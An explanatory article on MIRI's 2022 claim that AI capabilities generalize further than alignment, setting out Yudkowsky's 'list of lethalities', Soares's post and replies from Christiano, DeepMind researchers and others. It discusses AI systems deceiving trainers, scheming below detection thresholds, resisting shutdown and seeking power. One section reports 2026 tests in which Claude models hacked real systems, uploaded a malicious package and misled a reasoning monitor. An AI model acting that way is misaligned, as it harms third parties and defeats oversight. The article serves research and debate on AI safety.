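# The Sharp Left Turn in 2022: MIRI's Claim That AI Capabilities Generalize Further Than Alignment, and the First Replies

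## What did MIRI publish in 2022, and what does a reader need to know first?

The sharp left turn is a hypothetical event in AI development in which a system's abilities begin to work well in situations far from anything in its training, while the good behavior its developers trained into it stops working there. Nate Soares named the event in June 2022. Ten days earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky had published the same underlying claim as part of a longer argument that AI built by anything like current methods will kill everyone. The claim is usually shortened to "capabilities generalize further than alignment." Capabilities are what a system is able to do, and researchers call a system aligned when it pursues what its developers intend.

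Both men worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky started in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Soares was MIRI's executive director. The institute began as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and took its present name in 2013, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI's stated mission was to develop formal tools for designing safer and more reliable general-purpose AI systems.

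The 2022 posts continued an argument already under way in late 2021, when MIRI hosted a series of long, lightly edited text chats between Yudkowsky and more hopeful researchers, including Richard Ngo (who moved to OpenAI), Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center and Rohin Shah of DeepMind. Soares moderated the first chat, between Ngo and Yudkowsky. The last, in November 2021, was about why alignment might generalize less readily than capabilities.

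### The order of publication

Yudkowsky (2022) posted *AGI ruin: A list of lethalities* on 5 June 2022 on LessWrong, the forum where most of the exchange took place. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can match or surpass people across a wide range of tasks. The list has 43 numbered items, of which 1 to 9 concern strategy, 10 to 36 the technical problem, and 37 to 43 the state of the research field. Yudkowsky had tried several times to write something better organized and failed, so he published what he called a poorly organized list of rants rather than nothing. In item 41 he complains that nobody else had written such a list in the five or so years he had been too busy to do it.

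Soares's post *A central AI alignment problem* focuses on the claim, from items 21 and 22 of the list, that capabilities generalize further than alignment. Later pages sometimes date the post to July 2022, perhaps because MIRI's July newsletter announced it. GreaterWrong, an alternative front end to LessWrong, dates it to 15 June and Christiano's "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" to 19 June. Christiano was replying to the list, not to Soares.

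*On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (Soares, 2022) appeared on 12 July. It goes through current research proposals to explain why Soares thought the field was neglecting the problem. A month later, *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* responded item by item to the list of AGI ruin arguments. It collects the views of eight team members, who spoke for themselves and not for the company. The post is dated 12 August in the index in *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022), by the DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna, whose forum name is Vika.

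All of these are forum posts. Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares reported an experiment, so a reader has to judge their 2022 argument by its reasoning, its analogies and how well it fits what came later.

### The basic terms

Developers train modern AI systems instead of writing out the behavior they want line by line. They choose a numerical score, run the system on many examples, and let an automatic procedure gradually adjust the system's internal numbers to improve the score. Suppose a developer trains a program to move through mazes this way, scoring it on whether it reaches the exit. After enough mazes, it gets there nearly every time.

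Generalization is how far something learned in training carries over to situations unlike those in training. The maze program generalizes if it can find its way through a maze it wasn't trained on. In item 8, Yudkowsky argues that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because every method that works for red cars also works for blue. On this view, a system's abilities extend to uses the developer never asked for and might not want.

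A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it later encounters. For example, a program might be trained in mazes where every exit has a green door, then used in a building where the exits are red and the green doors open onto cupboards.

What the program does in the new building depends on its inner goal, the goal the trained system itself pursues. Outer optimization is the training process that selects a system by its score, and its target need not match the inner goal. The program may have learned to head for exits, or it may have learned to head for green doors. Both goals earned the same score in training, so the developer could not have told them apart from the results. If the program learned to head for green doors, it may take an efficient route through the new building to a cupboard with a green door. The example shows that a system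 can keep its skill in a new setting and still fail to do what its developer wants. MIRI needs a further argument to show that this will usually happen. It argues that many kinds of training push a system toward the same structure of good reasoning, while nothing comparable pulls its goals toward human ones.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that most goals give a capable agent reason to survive, gain resources and avoid being changed. Yudkowsky's stock illustration is a machine sent to fetch coffee, which cannot bring the coffee if it is dead. To have this reason to survive, the machine needs only a goal and enough foresight to notice what would get in the way, not a fear of death or an instinct for self-preservation. Yudkowsky assumes the thesis in his list, and in a preliminary note, point −3, he tells readers who do not already accept it that they need a different introduction.

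Shah's summary of Yudkowsky's argument, at the start of their November 2021 conversation, shows where the thesis fits. Developers select for systems that can do impressive things, and will eventually get systems that can carry out plans on a world-changing scale. That selection does not determine the goals of those plans. Most possible goals would have survival and power-seeking as subgoals, and those would lead to extinction. The summary concludes that people should expect a catastrophe unless they find a way to constrain the goals. Yudkowsky objected to this last step because it ruled out whole classes of solution in advance, and suggested "by default" instead. He also asked Shah not to call this his main argument, since he had shaped his answers to Ngo's questions. Shah was more optimistic, and thought there was a real chance that the planning would aim at a good enough goal without much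 work on alignment.

Corrigibility is the property that an AI lets its operators correct it or shut it down. A corrigible coffee machine stops when someone presses the off switch, even with the coffee half made. Developers have clear reasons to want this property, but it is in tension with the previous thesis. Soares imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains its system to let certain characters remove it from video games, finds that the training works, and decides that alignment is easy. In his story, that conclusion proves wrong once the system's abilities increase sharply.

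### How good does an aligned system have to be?

Alignment often means something fairly demanding. Ngo (2022), in *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, calls AGIs misaligned if their goals are very undesirable from a human perspective. Yudkowsky sets a much lower standard in point −2 of his list. He would accept a powerful AGI that carries out one enormous engineering task with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he would count alignment as solved if anyone survived. He thinks anyone who could get that far could get the risk below 5% with only slightly more effort. He does not require a mathematical proof of safety, a system that shares human values exactly, good answers to moral dilemmas, or certainty that nobody will die.

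Soares adopts the same threshold in a footnote and calls the pursuit of provable guarantees silly. He thinks the chance of extinction is very large, and says he does not rely on the argument, which critics often attribute to people who worry about AI, that even a tiny chance would justify the work because so much is at stake.

The safety threshold is low, but the system must also be able to do something big while leaving people alive. In item 5, Yudkowsky points out that a sponge is perfectly safe, but building one does nothing to stop another laboratory from destroying the world six months later. Soares describes a test case from Yudkowsky that combines both requirements. An AI must put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the level of their cells, and then do nothing else. Copying cells takes great capability. If the AI makes strawberries and not something else, that shows its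 developers can direct it. If it then stops, that shows it is corrigible, or something close to it.

Point −1 also limits the claim, because Yudkowsky does not think any of this is impossible in principle. If a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that turn out to work, he thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares these ideas to a change in the small mathematical functions inside neural networks. For decades most networks used a complicated function, the sigmoid, which made networks with many layers hard to train. Researchers eventually settled on a far simpler one, which returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, and it worked much better. Alignment may have simple answers too, but Yudkowsky argues that nobody has them yet, and that people will have to use the equivalent of sigmoids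 on the one attempt that counts.

### The first critical try and the pivotal act

Item 3 is about that attempt. A "critical" try is the first time anyone operates an AI at a level of intelligence where an unaligned system would kill everybody. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a system smart enough to design molecular machinery, and also to get onto the internet without permission and pay a person to assemble it. Another is a system that can get onto the internet and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacks. Developers can make many mistakes with weaker systems and learn from them, but at that level a bad enough mistake would kill everyone who could learn from it. He says practically all the real lethality comes from this, and that with unlimited retries people would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed.

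As one of the DeepMind respondents noted, Item 3 is close to true by definition if "dangerous" just means that failure implies extinction. The more important question is how much of what people learn from systems below the dangerous level still applies above it. Christiano's first objection, in June, was that Yudkowsky treats having only one critical try as if it meant learning nothing useful beforehand.

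In item 6, Yudkowsky explains why developers cannot simply stay below the line. Suitable chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving, so he estimates that two years after the first actor can destroy the world, five more will be able to. If the leading developer is careful and stops, a careless one will get there later. He therefore argues that somebody must use an early AGI to perform a "pivotal act", a very large task that prevents anyone else from building a catastrophic AGI. His example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He does not recommend this, and describes it as a mild overestimate of the power required.

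In item 7, Yudkowsky says there are no "weak" pivotal acts, meaning ones that an AI could perform while still too weak to be dangerous and that people could not already perform without it. He argues that stopping every other project takes a lot of power, and that a system with that much power is not weak enough to be safe. If he is right, developers who want to perform a pivotal act must deliberately use a machine that could kill everyone but does not.

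The argument depends most on politics here. If governments and companies could agree to hold back, or could use limited AI systems to help them agree, nobody would need a single decisive act by one machine. The DeepMind respondents disagreed with item 6 about as strongly as with anything on the list. They accepted that the period of acute risk has to end somehow, but rejected the assumption that a few people would end it in one unilateral act. Item 6 also depends on items 4 and 5, on cooperation and on weaker systems, which several of the respondents thought were open questions.

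### A normal problem that few people work on

Soares describes alignment as "a normal problem of mastering some scientific field", of a kind humanity has solved many times. Readers often conclude that MIRI thought alignment extraordinarily hard, but he calls that reading of his own views "flatly false". He thinks alignment might be somewhat harder than physics because intelligence is more complicated, or somewhat easier because people can observe a working mind from the inside. He adds that it is harder because people probably have to master the subject before they have spent much time working with general intelligences, which he expects to kill everyone by accident within a few years if no pivotal act occurs. He writes that even this added difficulty would not be enough to take away his hope.

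He was pessimistic because, in his view, almost nobody was working on the parts of the problem he considered central, and he did not expect most people to be convinced that they must until it was too late. This makes his position easier to argue with than a bare claim that the problem is hard, since anyone can check whether the research being done in 2022 was relevant to those parts. His position also depends on whether he picked the right parts, which most of his critics disputed.

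Yudkowsky was more pessimistic than Soares about what more effort would achieve. Soares hoped new researchers would read his post and work directly on the hard part. In item 38 of his list, Yudkowsky describes the problems as out of reach for the field as it stood, and says another billion dollars would produce mostly noise because the field could not recognize real progress if it happened. Rob Bensinger (2022) notes in MIRI's *July 2022 Newsletter* that Yudkowsky counted MIRI among the failing groups.

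## Why would alignment trained in safe conditions have to hold in dangerous ones?

If the first serious mistake at a dangerous level of ability is fatal, developers have to do all their alignment training below that level and rely on that training to hold above it. In items 10 to 14 of his list, Yudkowsky argues that developers are in this situation. Suppose a company wants an AI system to run a biology laboratory. It trains the system on software simulations of experiments, reagents and robot arms, raising its score for useful results and lowering it for anything unsafe. After millions of runs the safety record is spotless, and the company puts the system in charge of a real laboratory with real staff, suppliers and pathogens.

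### Items 10 to 14

Item 10 assumes that nobody can train a system on actions that would kill the trainer. The company can score and correct a simulated leak as often as it likes, but it cannot let the system start a real epidemic and correct it afterwards. The good behavior therefore has to come from training at a level where even a badly aligned system is too weak to do lethal harm, which Yudkowsky calls "passively safe", and then survive a large distribution shift. Yudkowsky doubts that a system much smarter than people is passively safe even in a simulation, since it could probably escape through any output that people read.

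A cautious company might try to avoid the shift by using the system only for tasks it has already rehearsed. In item 11, Yudkowsky replies that the tasks that matter can't be rehearsed enough, because a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology would be too expensive and nobody could try a thousand times to burn the world's GPUs without being noticed. A system that can do such things has skills that extend far beyond its training, so its alignment has to extend equally far. In the laboratory, the simulator contains only the biology that its programmers already understood. If the company wants a new class of drugs, the system will have to work out the rest in the real building. Item 11 depends on the earlier claim that no weak pivotal act exists. Someone who expects many modest, well-rehearsed uses of AI to reduce the danger has little reason to accept the argument.

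In item 12 Yudkowsky treats an increase in intelligence as a distribution shift. A smarter system has more external options and probably new ways of thinking, so a problem may be absent at the lower level or may return after a fix that seemed to work. Suppose the company keeps improving its laboratory system. The old version had only the approved ways to get a reagent. The new one finds that one supplier never checks orders and that a night technician who is short of money might take a bribe. The company never penalized either route, because no earlier version had found them.

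Item 13 is about problems that appear late. Yudkowsky's example is a system that changes its outward behavior to look more aligned than it is, in order to deceive its programmers and perhaps the training score too. He uses this example to make a rough estimate. If developers know nothing else, they might guess that deception falls in the middle of the order in which problems appear, so about half of the problems would come after it. The estimate depends entirely on that guess. A stronger point is that deception makes the evidence unreliable. Once the laboratory system understands that people read its logs, developers can no longer tell from a clean log whether the system is safe or only writes logs that look safe. Yudkowsky accepts that developers could provoke late problems early and study them, but he thinks this helps only as far as they foresee all the problems, reproduce them, and find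 fixes that still work on the dangerous system.

In item 14, Yudkowsky argues that a system cannot seriously consider killing and replacing its programmers until it expects to succeed and sees little to gain by waiting another month. It would therefore first face that choice when it was already dangerous. Its developers could train it earlier not to take over a simulated world, but he expects such training to produce patchy, local fixes that would almost certainly break in a much smarter system. The people supervising it would also be in an unfamiliar situation, since all their habits come from working with systems that could not defeat them.

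If all five premises are true, alignment has to carry over a long way, and developers cannot fully check beforehand whether it will. The premises do not imply that it will fail to carry over. Yudkowsky gives his reasons for expecting failure later in the list, mainly in items 16 to 22.

### Christiano's replies

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano disputes the length of the gap more than its existence. He argues (disagreement 9) that current training methods do not require one "drastic" move from low intelligence to high. Developers can keep training as ability grows, and he sees nothing in the foreseeable ways of building AI that would force them to stop early and hope the alignment holds. On this view, the company in the example would give the system one bench, watch it, train it further and then give it another, rather than hand over the building in one day.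 Each version would be trained at nearly the level at which it worked. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is in effect predicting that the nature of AI will change a great deal, and calls this "clearly overconfident".

The reply works only if progress is gradual enough to include the steps in between. Vanessa Kosoy's *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023) traces this and other disagreements to how fast AI will improve. Kosoy expects some of the remaining progress to come in spurts, because people seem to have learning abilities that current AI lacks. Yudkowsky also expects fast gains, in item 15. If Kosoy and Yudkowsky are right, the company might find that its system had gone from one bench to the whole building between two rounds of training.

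Christiano's disagreement 15 responds to item 11's point about the cost of rehearsal. He expects early transformative systems to learn smaller tasks with quick feedback and then combine those abilities in large collaborative projects, with many people involved at first and fewer later. The company would train its system on tasks that give an answer within days, such as designing an assay, reading a result or checking a colleague's calculation. It would then combine these abilities in a project to invent a class of drugs, without having to rehearse the whole project.

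If human overseers could check each small step separately, a hostile system would have little to work with, but Kosoy doubts that hard work divides up so neatly. A reader can verify a formal proof one line at a time, but a complicated informal argument may require the reader to learn a new way of thinking, which nobody can learn from one small piece. The system might also attack the computers it runs on instead of its overseers. The laboratory example also suggests that steps can each be harmless and still add up to something dangerous, as when separate teams order fragments of the same pathogen. Dividing the work into small steps does weaken item 11, because it removes much of the need for a single leap in skill, but somebody still has to judge the whole project.

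Christiano's disagreement 16 is about problems that appear late. He thinks researchers can study deceptive systems in advance, and that Yudkowsky's argument about the other half of the problems does not change the odds. Developers who fail to solve deception die whatever the other problems are, while those who solve it can see the remaining problems and work on them. The forum post *Continuity assumptions* supports this hope, arguing that gradual progress should produce systems that try to deceive and are bad at it. An early version of the laboratory system would falsify its logs clumsily, and the company could learn from catching it. Christiano's argument is sound if there is time between one problem and the next, and if developers can tell a system that has stopped deceiving them from one that has become better at it.

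### What MIRI can answer

Commenting on Kosoy's review, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody can solve these problems by "twiddling systems weak enough to be passively safe" and hoping that the behavior carries over to dangerous levels. He does not expect theory alone to solve them either. He thinks guessing the right method is impossibly hard even with some safe attempts on weaker systems, and he wants humanity to stop and increase its own intelligence first.

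He and Soares developed the answer in 2025 around their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, objected in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) that AI's abilities had so far grown continuously, if exponentially, which gives developers more than one chance to get alignment right. The book's online supplement, which a reader quoted in the discussion under Barak's post, answers this objection with an example. If you were thinking of making your co-worker Bob dictator of the country, you might test him by making him mock dictator of the town. Bob may behave very well, but the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the job. The test never has him choose how to act when nobody can stop him, and neither would a longer series of similar tests.

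Barak answered that there will be many generations of Bob. One might be the actual mayor of a town, and a later one might run a province. For all of them to seem perfectly helpful until the last day, each would have to hide its intentions without a single slip while still failing at many other things. Barak finds this very unlikely and expects increasingly large failures along the way. Humanity might ignore them, but then it would have had many chances and missed them all.

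Another participant in the discussion agreed that researchers will probably be able to study scheming systems, which hide their intentions, but described a case in which studying them would not be enough. Suppose every schemer above ability level X can reliably avoid detection, and takeover becomes possible at a much higher level Y. Researchers can then study only schemers below X, but their methods have to work all the way up to Y. The schemers they catch may also be unrepresentative of the ones they miss. Christiano's reply on late problems works only if X and Y are close together, and nobody in the exchange had a way to measure either.

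The strength of item 14 is a matter of judgment. One critic in the same thread accepted that the safe and fatal regimes differ, but pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The difference matters only if it affects whether alignment holds. MIRI's case is strongest here, because a real chance of winning changes what a system with bad goals has reason to do, however gradually its abilities grew. Gradual training answers much of item 12 but not this point. But the point applies only to systems that already have bad goals, and it gives no reason to think that careful training would produce them.

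### The 2026 cybersecurity incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes something close to the laboratory example. Versions of the company's Claude model broke into real computer systems four times during tests of their hacking ability. The tests required them to extract secret data from a target machine in a fictional scenario. They were told in every prompt that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a real security company's database.

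Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Anthropic's researchers edited that evidence and reran the model from points in the record. Clearer signs that the situation was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but they did not meaningfully change its actions unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped. Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness. It did not find a definite cause, but notes that many of its training environments are simulations, which may incline its models to conclude that they are in one whenever they are uncertain.

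A habit from safe conditions carried over to the real internet and did harm there, which is the sort of thing item 10 would lead one to expect. But the fault was already visible in training, at a low rate and in milder forms, so this was not a case of good behavior breaking down. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model had excused reckless, dishonest or destructive acts on the grounds that the setting was simulated.

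Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of anything so severe. They had never included a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution and mixed signs about whether it was real. That supports the worry in items 12 and 13 that testing in safe conditions misses problems, but the faults were not new, since Anthropic had reported milder versions in earlier models. Once Anthropic knew what to look for, it could reproduce the behavior in a simulated replica, where Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. Mythos 5.1 was the most capable of the models compared, so greater capability did not bring worse behavior among them.

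Training also helped. A version of Mythos 5 trained in more of the environments that reward a model for respecting limits showed less biased reasoning, and Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left such environments out of the released model's training. The episode fits Christiano's and Barak's expectations quite well, since people survived the failure, studied it and partly repaired it. The repair is far from complete, as harmful actions still occurred in about a third of runs. The problem was also not limited to one faulty setup. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately switched on internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations.

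The incidents provide little evidence about the deception in item 13. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight, and no goal beyond the assigned task. There were smaller signs of trouble. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. In the PyPI case, one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which reads a model's reasoning along with its actions, flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the talk of a simulation in that reasoning misled the monitor too. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half.

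Item 11 did not apply, since Anthropic could repeat the exercise cheaply, and no model had anything like the option in item 14. A mild form of item 14's difficulty did appear, however. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had treated at least part of the situation as fake, correctly, since the replica was a simulation. Anthropic is therefore cautious about how far the improvement in its newer models extends to the real world. It also expects that future models' actions may become too sophisticated for its tests to simulate realistically.

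## Why would capabilities generalize further than alignment?

The gap between safe training and dangerous use matters most if good behavior carries over less well than skill does. Yudkowsky argues in items 16 to 22 of his list that this happens, and Soares gives a shorter version of the same argument. Both illustrate it with evolution, which produced people who can fly to the Moon but don't try to have as many descendants as possible. Part of the argument concerns only how training works, so readers can assess that part without deciding what evolution shows.

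### The argument

According to item 22, a relatively simple core structure explains why complicated thinking machines work at all. People learned rocket engineering although evolution never selected anyone for it, which suggests that hunting and engineering draw on much the same abilities. Soares compares this structure to arithmetic, where the same few laws lie behind many separate facts about pooling and sharing bags of apples. He thinks many kinds of training likewise teach a system the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. He calls this common structure an attractor well. A ball released anywhere on the side of a bowl rolls to the bottom, and he thinks a system trained far enough similarly ends up reasoning well, whatever its training tasks were.

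According to Item 21, training corrects a system's false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, which lower its score. Training also corrects bad ways of forming beliefs, which make predictions fail in many places at once. Even badly designed training improves a system's knowledge. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a recent post written at the AI company Goodfire, gives the example of a developer who means to train a model on weather data but loads Spanish Wikipedia by mistake. The model will be poor at reciting weather data, but it will still know more than before.

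Goals get no such correction. If a goal leads to the right actions in every training case and the wrong ones elsewhere, it causes no false predictions and doesn't lower the system's training score. Soares therefore calls what the system is trying to achieve a "free parameter" of the attractor well. Two systems can reason equally well and want different things, and he sees no comparable well drawing a system's goals toward those its developers prefer.

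In items 17 to 20, Yudkowsky explains why he doubts that developers can supply the missing correction themselves. He argues that they can score only outward behavior, and have no general method for putting a chosen property inside a system or checking that it is there (item 17). A system can also earn a high score by deceiving or replacing the people who award it (item 18). In item 19, he argues that training works on what a system senses and the score it receives, and that nobody knows how to aim its goals at the things behind those signals. For example, a hospital wants healthy patients but might train a system on their charts. He adds in item 20 that human raters make regular, predictable mistakes, so a system that learns perfectly from their ratings learns the mistakes too.

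So far the argument shows only that training leaves the goal open. To conclude that the goal will probably be a bad one, MIRI also has to show that acceptable goals are a small share of those that fit the training. Ronny Fernandez defends this step in tweets that a commenter copied into the discussion under Soares's post. He says that ideal reasoning has a short description, so there are many routes to something close to it. Because human values have no such short description, he argues, only a small share of possible general intelligences are ones that people would be glad to have built.

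Soares also claims that growing capabilities damage the alignment a system already has, because a capable planner has reasons to get around restrictions such as having to accept shutdown. This claim depends on instrumental convergence, which the rest of his argument does not need.

### A toy example: two goals with one score

Suppose a car dealer trains an AI to inspect used cars. The AI reports each car as safe or unsafe, then a mechanic examines the car and awards a point if the report matches the mechanic's finding. There are 1,000 cars in training, and the mechanic is right about all of them. The AI might acquire goal A, which is to report each car's real condition, or goal B, which is to report whatever the mechanic will find.

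| Car | Real condition | Mechanic's finding | Report under A | Report under B | Points (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In training, worn brakes | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | 1, 1 |
| In training, sound car | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | 1, 1 |
| After training, hidden crack in the axle | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | Safe | None awarded |

Both goals earn 1,000 points. Training adjusts a system according to differences in score, and here there are none. Probability theory gives the same answer for a developer who tries to infer the goal from the results:

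odds of A over B after training = odds before training × (chance of these scores under A ÷ chance of these scores under B)

Each goal makes a perfect score certain, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. If the developer thought A twice as likely as B at the start, A is still twice as likely after 1,000 perfect reports, and testing more cars of the same kind wouldn't change that.

Now suppose the AI also falsely believes that a certain brand of brake pad never wears out. It will call some unsafe cars safe, lose points, and drop the belief. If no car in training has those pads, the AI can still find the error later, when a car it called safe fails to stop. But an AI with goal B may know that the car with the cracked axle is dangerous, and because it has made no error by its own standard, it has nothing to correct.

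The dealer is worse off if the mechanic sometimes makes mistakes. If the mechanic misjudges 10 of the 1,000 cars, goal A earns 990 points and goal B still earns 1,000. Training then favors the wrong goal, as in item 20.

But the system may still learn goal A when the two goals tie. That depends on which goal is easier to learn, and the example gives no reason to think B is easier, since B requires a model of the mechanic as well as of the car. The dealer can also break the tie by damaging a few axles on purpose and scoring the reports against the known damage. This works for any difference between the goals that somebody has thought to test.

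### CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) had already described a simple case of a system that kept its skill but pursued the wrong goal. The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only thing worth points. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

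Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization in a way that separates it from ordinary incompetence. It occurs when an agent earns little of the intended reward in a new setting, and the path it takes there is more probable, on average, if it was pursuing some reward than if it was following a routine with no goal.

An agent that runs to the right will often touch the coin by accident, so the raw success rate can be misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on correcting the fault, an agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the agent may have done better only because it was more skilled at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

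More varied training largely fixed the problem. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's test behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent could learn to find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over only the rightmost 20%.

Results in other games were less reassuring. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and in new mazes it went to that corner and ignored the cheese. Even when they spread the cheese over a wider region in training, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, the reward was a yellow line, so training left open whether the agent should pursue color or shape. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem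 89% of the time.

These experiments used small agents in simple games, and the researchers designed the ambiguity themselves. The results show that an agent can keep its skills while pursuing the wrong goal, as MIRI's argument requires, and that a few well-chosen examples may correct the goal. The examples worked because the researchers knew which feature to vary and could safely show the agent both cases. Yudkowsky objects that developers will have neither advantage where a mistake would be fatal.

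### Does good reasoning have a single structure?

Several commenters under Soares's post, whom the stored page does not name, challenged the premises. One had looked for a core of good decision-making in probability theory, the scientific method and the mathematics of agents that act on proofs, and each time found less of one than expected. This commenter wrote that the existence of such a core is a substantial claim about the world, and that each failure to find it is a reason to doubt that it exists.

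The doubt is reasonable. If there is no common core, there is less reason to expect many abilities to arrive together in a sudden jump. But the asymmetry between beliefs and goals would remain, because evidence would still reveal a false belief about brake pads but would not correct goal B.

Another commenter agreed that accurate thinking and the coherent pursuit of goals each have a logical structure, but asked why an AI should acquire both at about the same time. Someone before the industrial revolution might have reasoned that matter and energy are fundamentally the same, and that people would soon command enormous amounts of energy, so they would soon be able to create enormous amounts of matter. The first premise is true, but the conclusion is false because making even a little matter takes an enormous amount of energy. Perhaps scientific skill likewise comes long before a stubborn attachment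 to goals.

This objection goes further than the first. If a system does excellent chemistry when asked but has no lasting aims of its own, there are no lasting aims for training to set badly, and developers could use the system to work on alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares think the two structures are basically one, because finding out how the world works and getting things done in it both mean choosing actions for their consequences. The commenter asked how far apart in time the two might arrive, but neither the list nor the post gives an estimate.

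### Could values have an attractor of their own?

A third commenter accepted that corrigibility generalizes badly but thought that ordinary values generalize tolerably well, and that the methods people use to weigh one value against another generalize very well. This commenter suspected that the pull toward such methods is stronger than the pull toward capabilities. In this commenter's account, reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions, leads different parts of a large network to specialize in different situations, and each part acquires something like its own values. When those values conflict, the system has to reconcile them to act coherently. It can look for a joint policy and check for cases in which that policy badly violates one of the values, much as moral philosophers test a theory by looking for counterexamples.

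If that is right, many kinds of training would also produce a second structure, a method of reconciling values. But using the same method does not lead everyone to the same values. A system that begins with no concern for people could reflect carefully and still end with none. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* gives an example. A developer tries to train a model to be nice, but flaws in the data also reward it for making people psychologically dependent on it. Later the model notices that it has both desires. It might drop the dependence, drop the niceness, or merge them into something new. It would make that choice by its present values, because a bad choice would not cause an obvious failure, such as a bridge collapsing, that could correct it.

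A fourth commenter suggested that the correction could come from outside. A more capable AI will understand people better, so if its goal refers to what people would want on reflection, its understanding of that goal should improve with its abilities. A defender of Soares's post agreed that this kind of basin exists but disputed its size, writing that "capabilities are the Grand Canyon; alignment with human values is a teacup". A system that lands partway into either will be drawn the rest of the way in, but the canyon is far easier to hit. The defender added that gaining capabilities would probably destroy any alignment the system already had, because so large a change is hard on anything fragile.

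The comparison makes MIRI's view clear, but the sizes in it are assumed, not measured. It also makes hitting the teacup seem close to luck, although developers aim at it. How well they can aim depends on how much a system must learn about human values and how much of that it would learn anyway.

### Kumar's list of arguments on both sides

Ramana Kumar, a member of DeepMind's alignment team, addressed this question, among others, in *Will Capabilities Generalise More?*, which Vika's index dates to 29 June 2022. Kumar thought Yudkowsky and Soares had not argued for their claim in much detail, so he collected the arguments he could find or devise, nine for it and seven against.

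Some of the nine restate the argument above. Others are about money and effort. Data about the world is cheaper and more plentiful than data about what people prefer, and when systems are less capable, companies earn more by improving their capabilities than their alignment. Capabilities could therefore advance faster than alignment even if alignment were no harder in principle. This would be a reason for companies to spend differently, but it doesn't support Soares's point about attractors.

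On the other side, Kumar notes that a system needs a great deal of knowledge to be capable but may need only a pointer to part of that knowledge to be aligned. Training the language model GPT-3 cost millions of dollars, while adjusting it to write the summaries people preferred cost thousands, because the model had already learned most of what a good summary requires. If human values work the same way, alignment can improve along with capabilities at little extra cost. The length of a full description of human values would then matter less than Fernandez supposes, because the model needs only to pick out something it already represents.

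The summaries show that a small adjustment can be enough to point an AI at a target, but not that it was pointed accurately. In the used-car example, the AI needs to understand both cars and mechanics, and one small adjustment would aim it at either. Aiming it at "what is true" could take as little adjustment as aiming it at "what the rater will approve", and the training cases may not distinguish the two.

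Kumar also questions the claim that reality corrects only beliefs. Developers train on preference data too, so a model is penalized for bad behavior just as it is for bad predictions. As systems improve, they can help produce larger and more varied sets of this data, eventually enough to constrain even a very capable system. One commenter under the post replied that this training corrects the model only according to its score, which differs from what people want, so a model that successfully deceives its raters gains points.

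In another exchange on this point, one commenter argued that someone has to notice when a training signal has gone wrong, and that people often can't, even in hindsight. Whatever they use to notice problems is then the real signal, and it is a poor one. TurnTrout replied that a training signal doesn't have to be safe to maximize, because a system need not try to maximize it. The signal strengthens some habits of thought and weakens others, so a model penalized each time it lies may become honest without caring about penalties. After discussing it in person, TurnTrout still thought the original claim was badly put, but agreed that developers can't solve alignment just by watching whether a system behaves well, without some theory of what is going on inside it.

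TurnTrout's point weakens items 18 and 20, which warn about systems that pursue their reward, but it does not weaken item 17. A penalty for lying might produce honesty or a habit of lying only where nobody checks, and the observed behavior would be the same in both cases.

### The opposite thesis

In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Beren Millidge argued the reverse. He wrote the post in response to a passing remark in a machine-learning paper that reward models usually generalize better than the systems they train. A reward model is a program that scores another system's outputs as a human rater would. Millidge notes that it is often just a small layer on top of a large language model, and that developers put little effort into training it. This suggests that judging an outcome is much easier than bringing it about.

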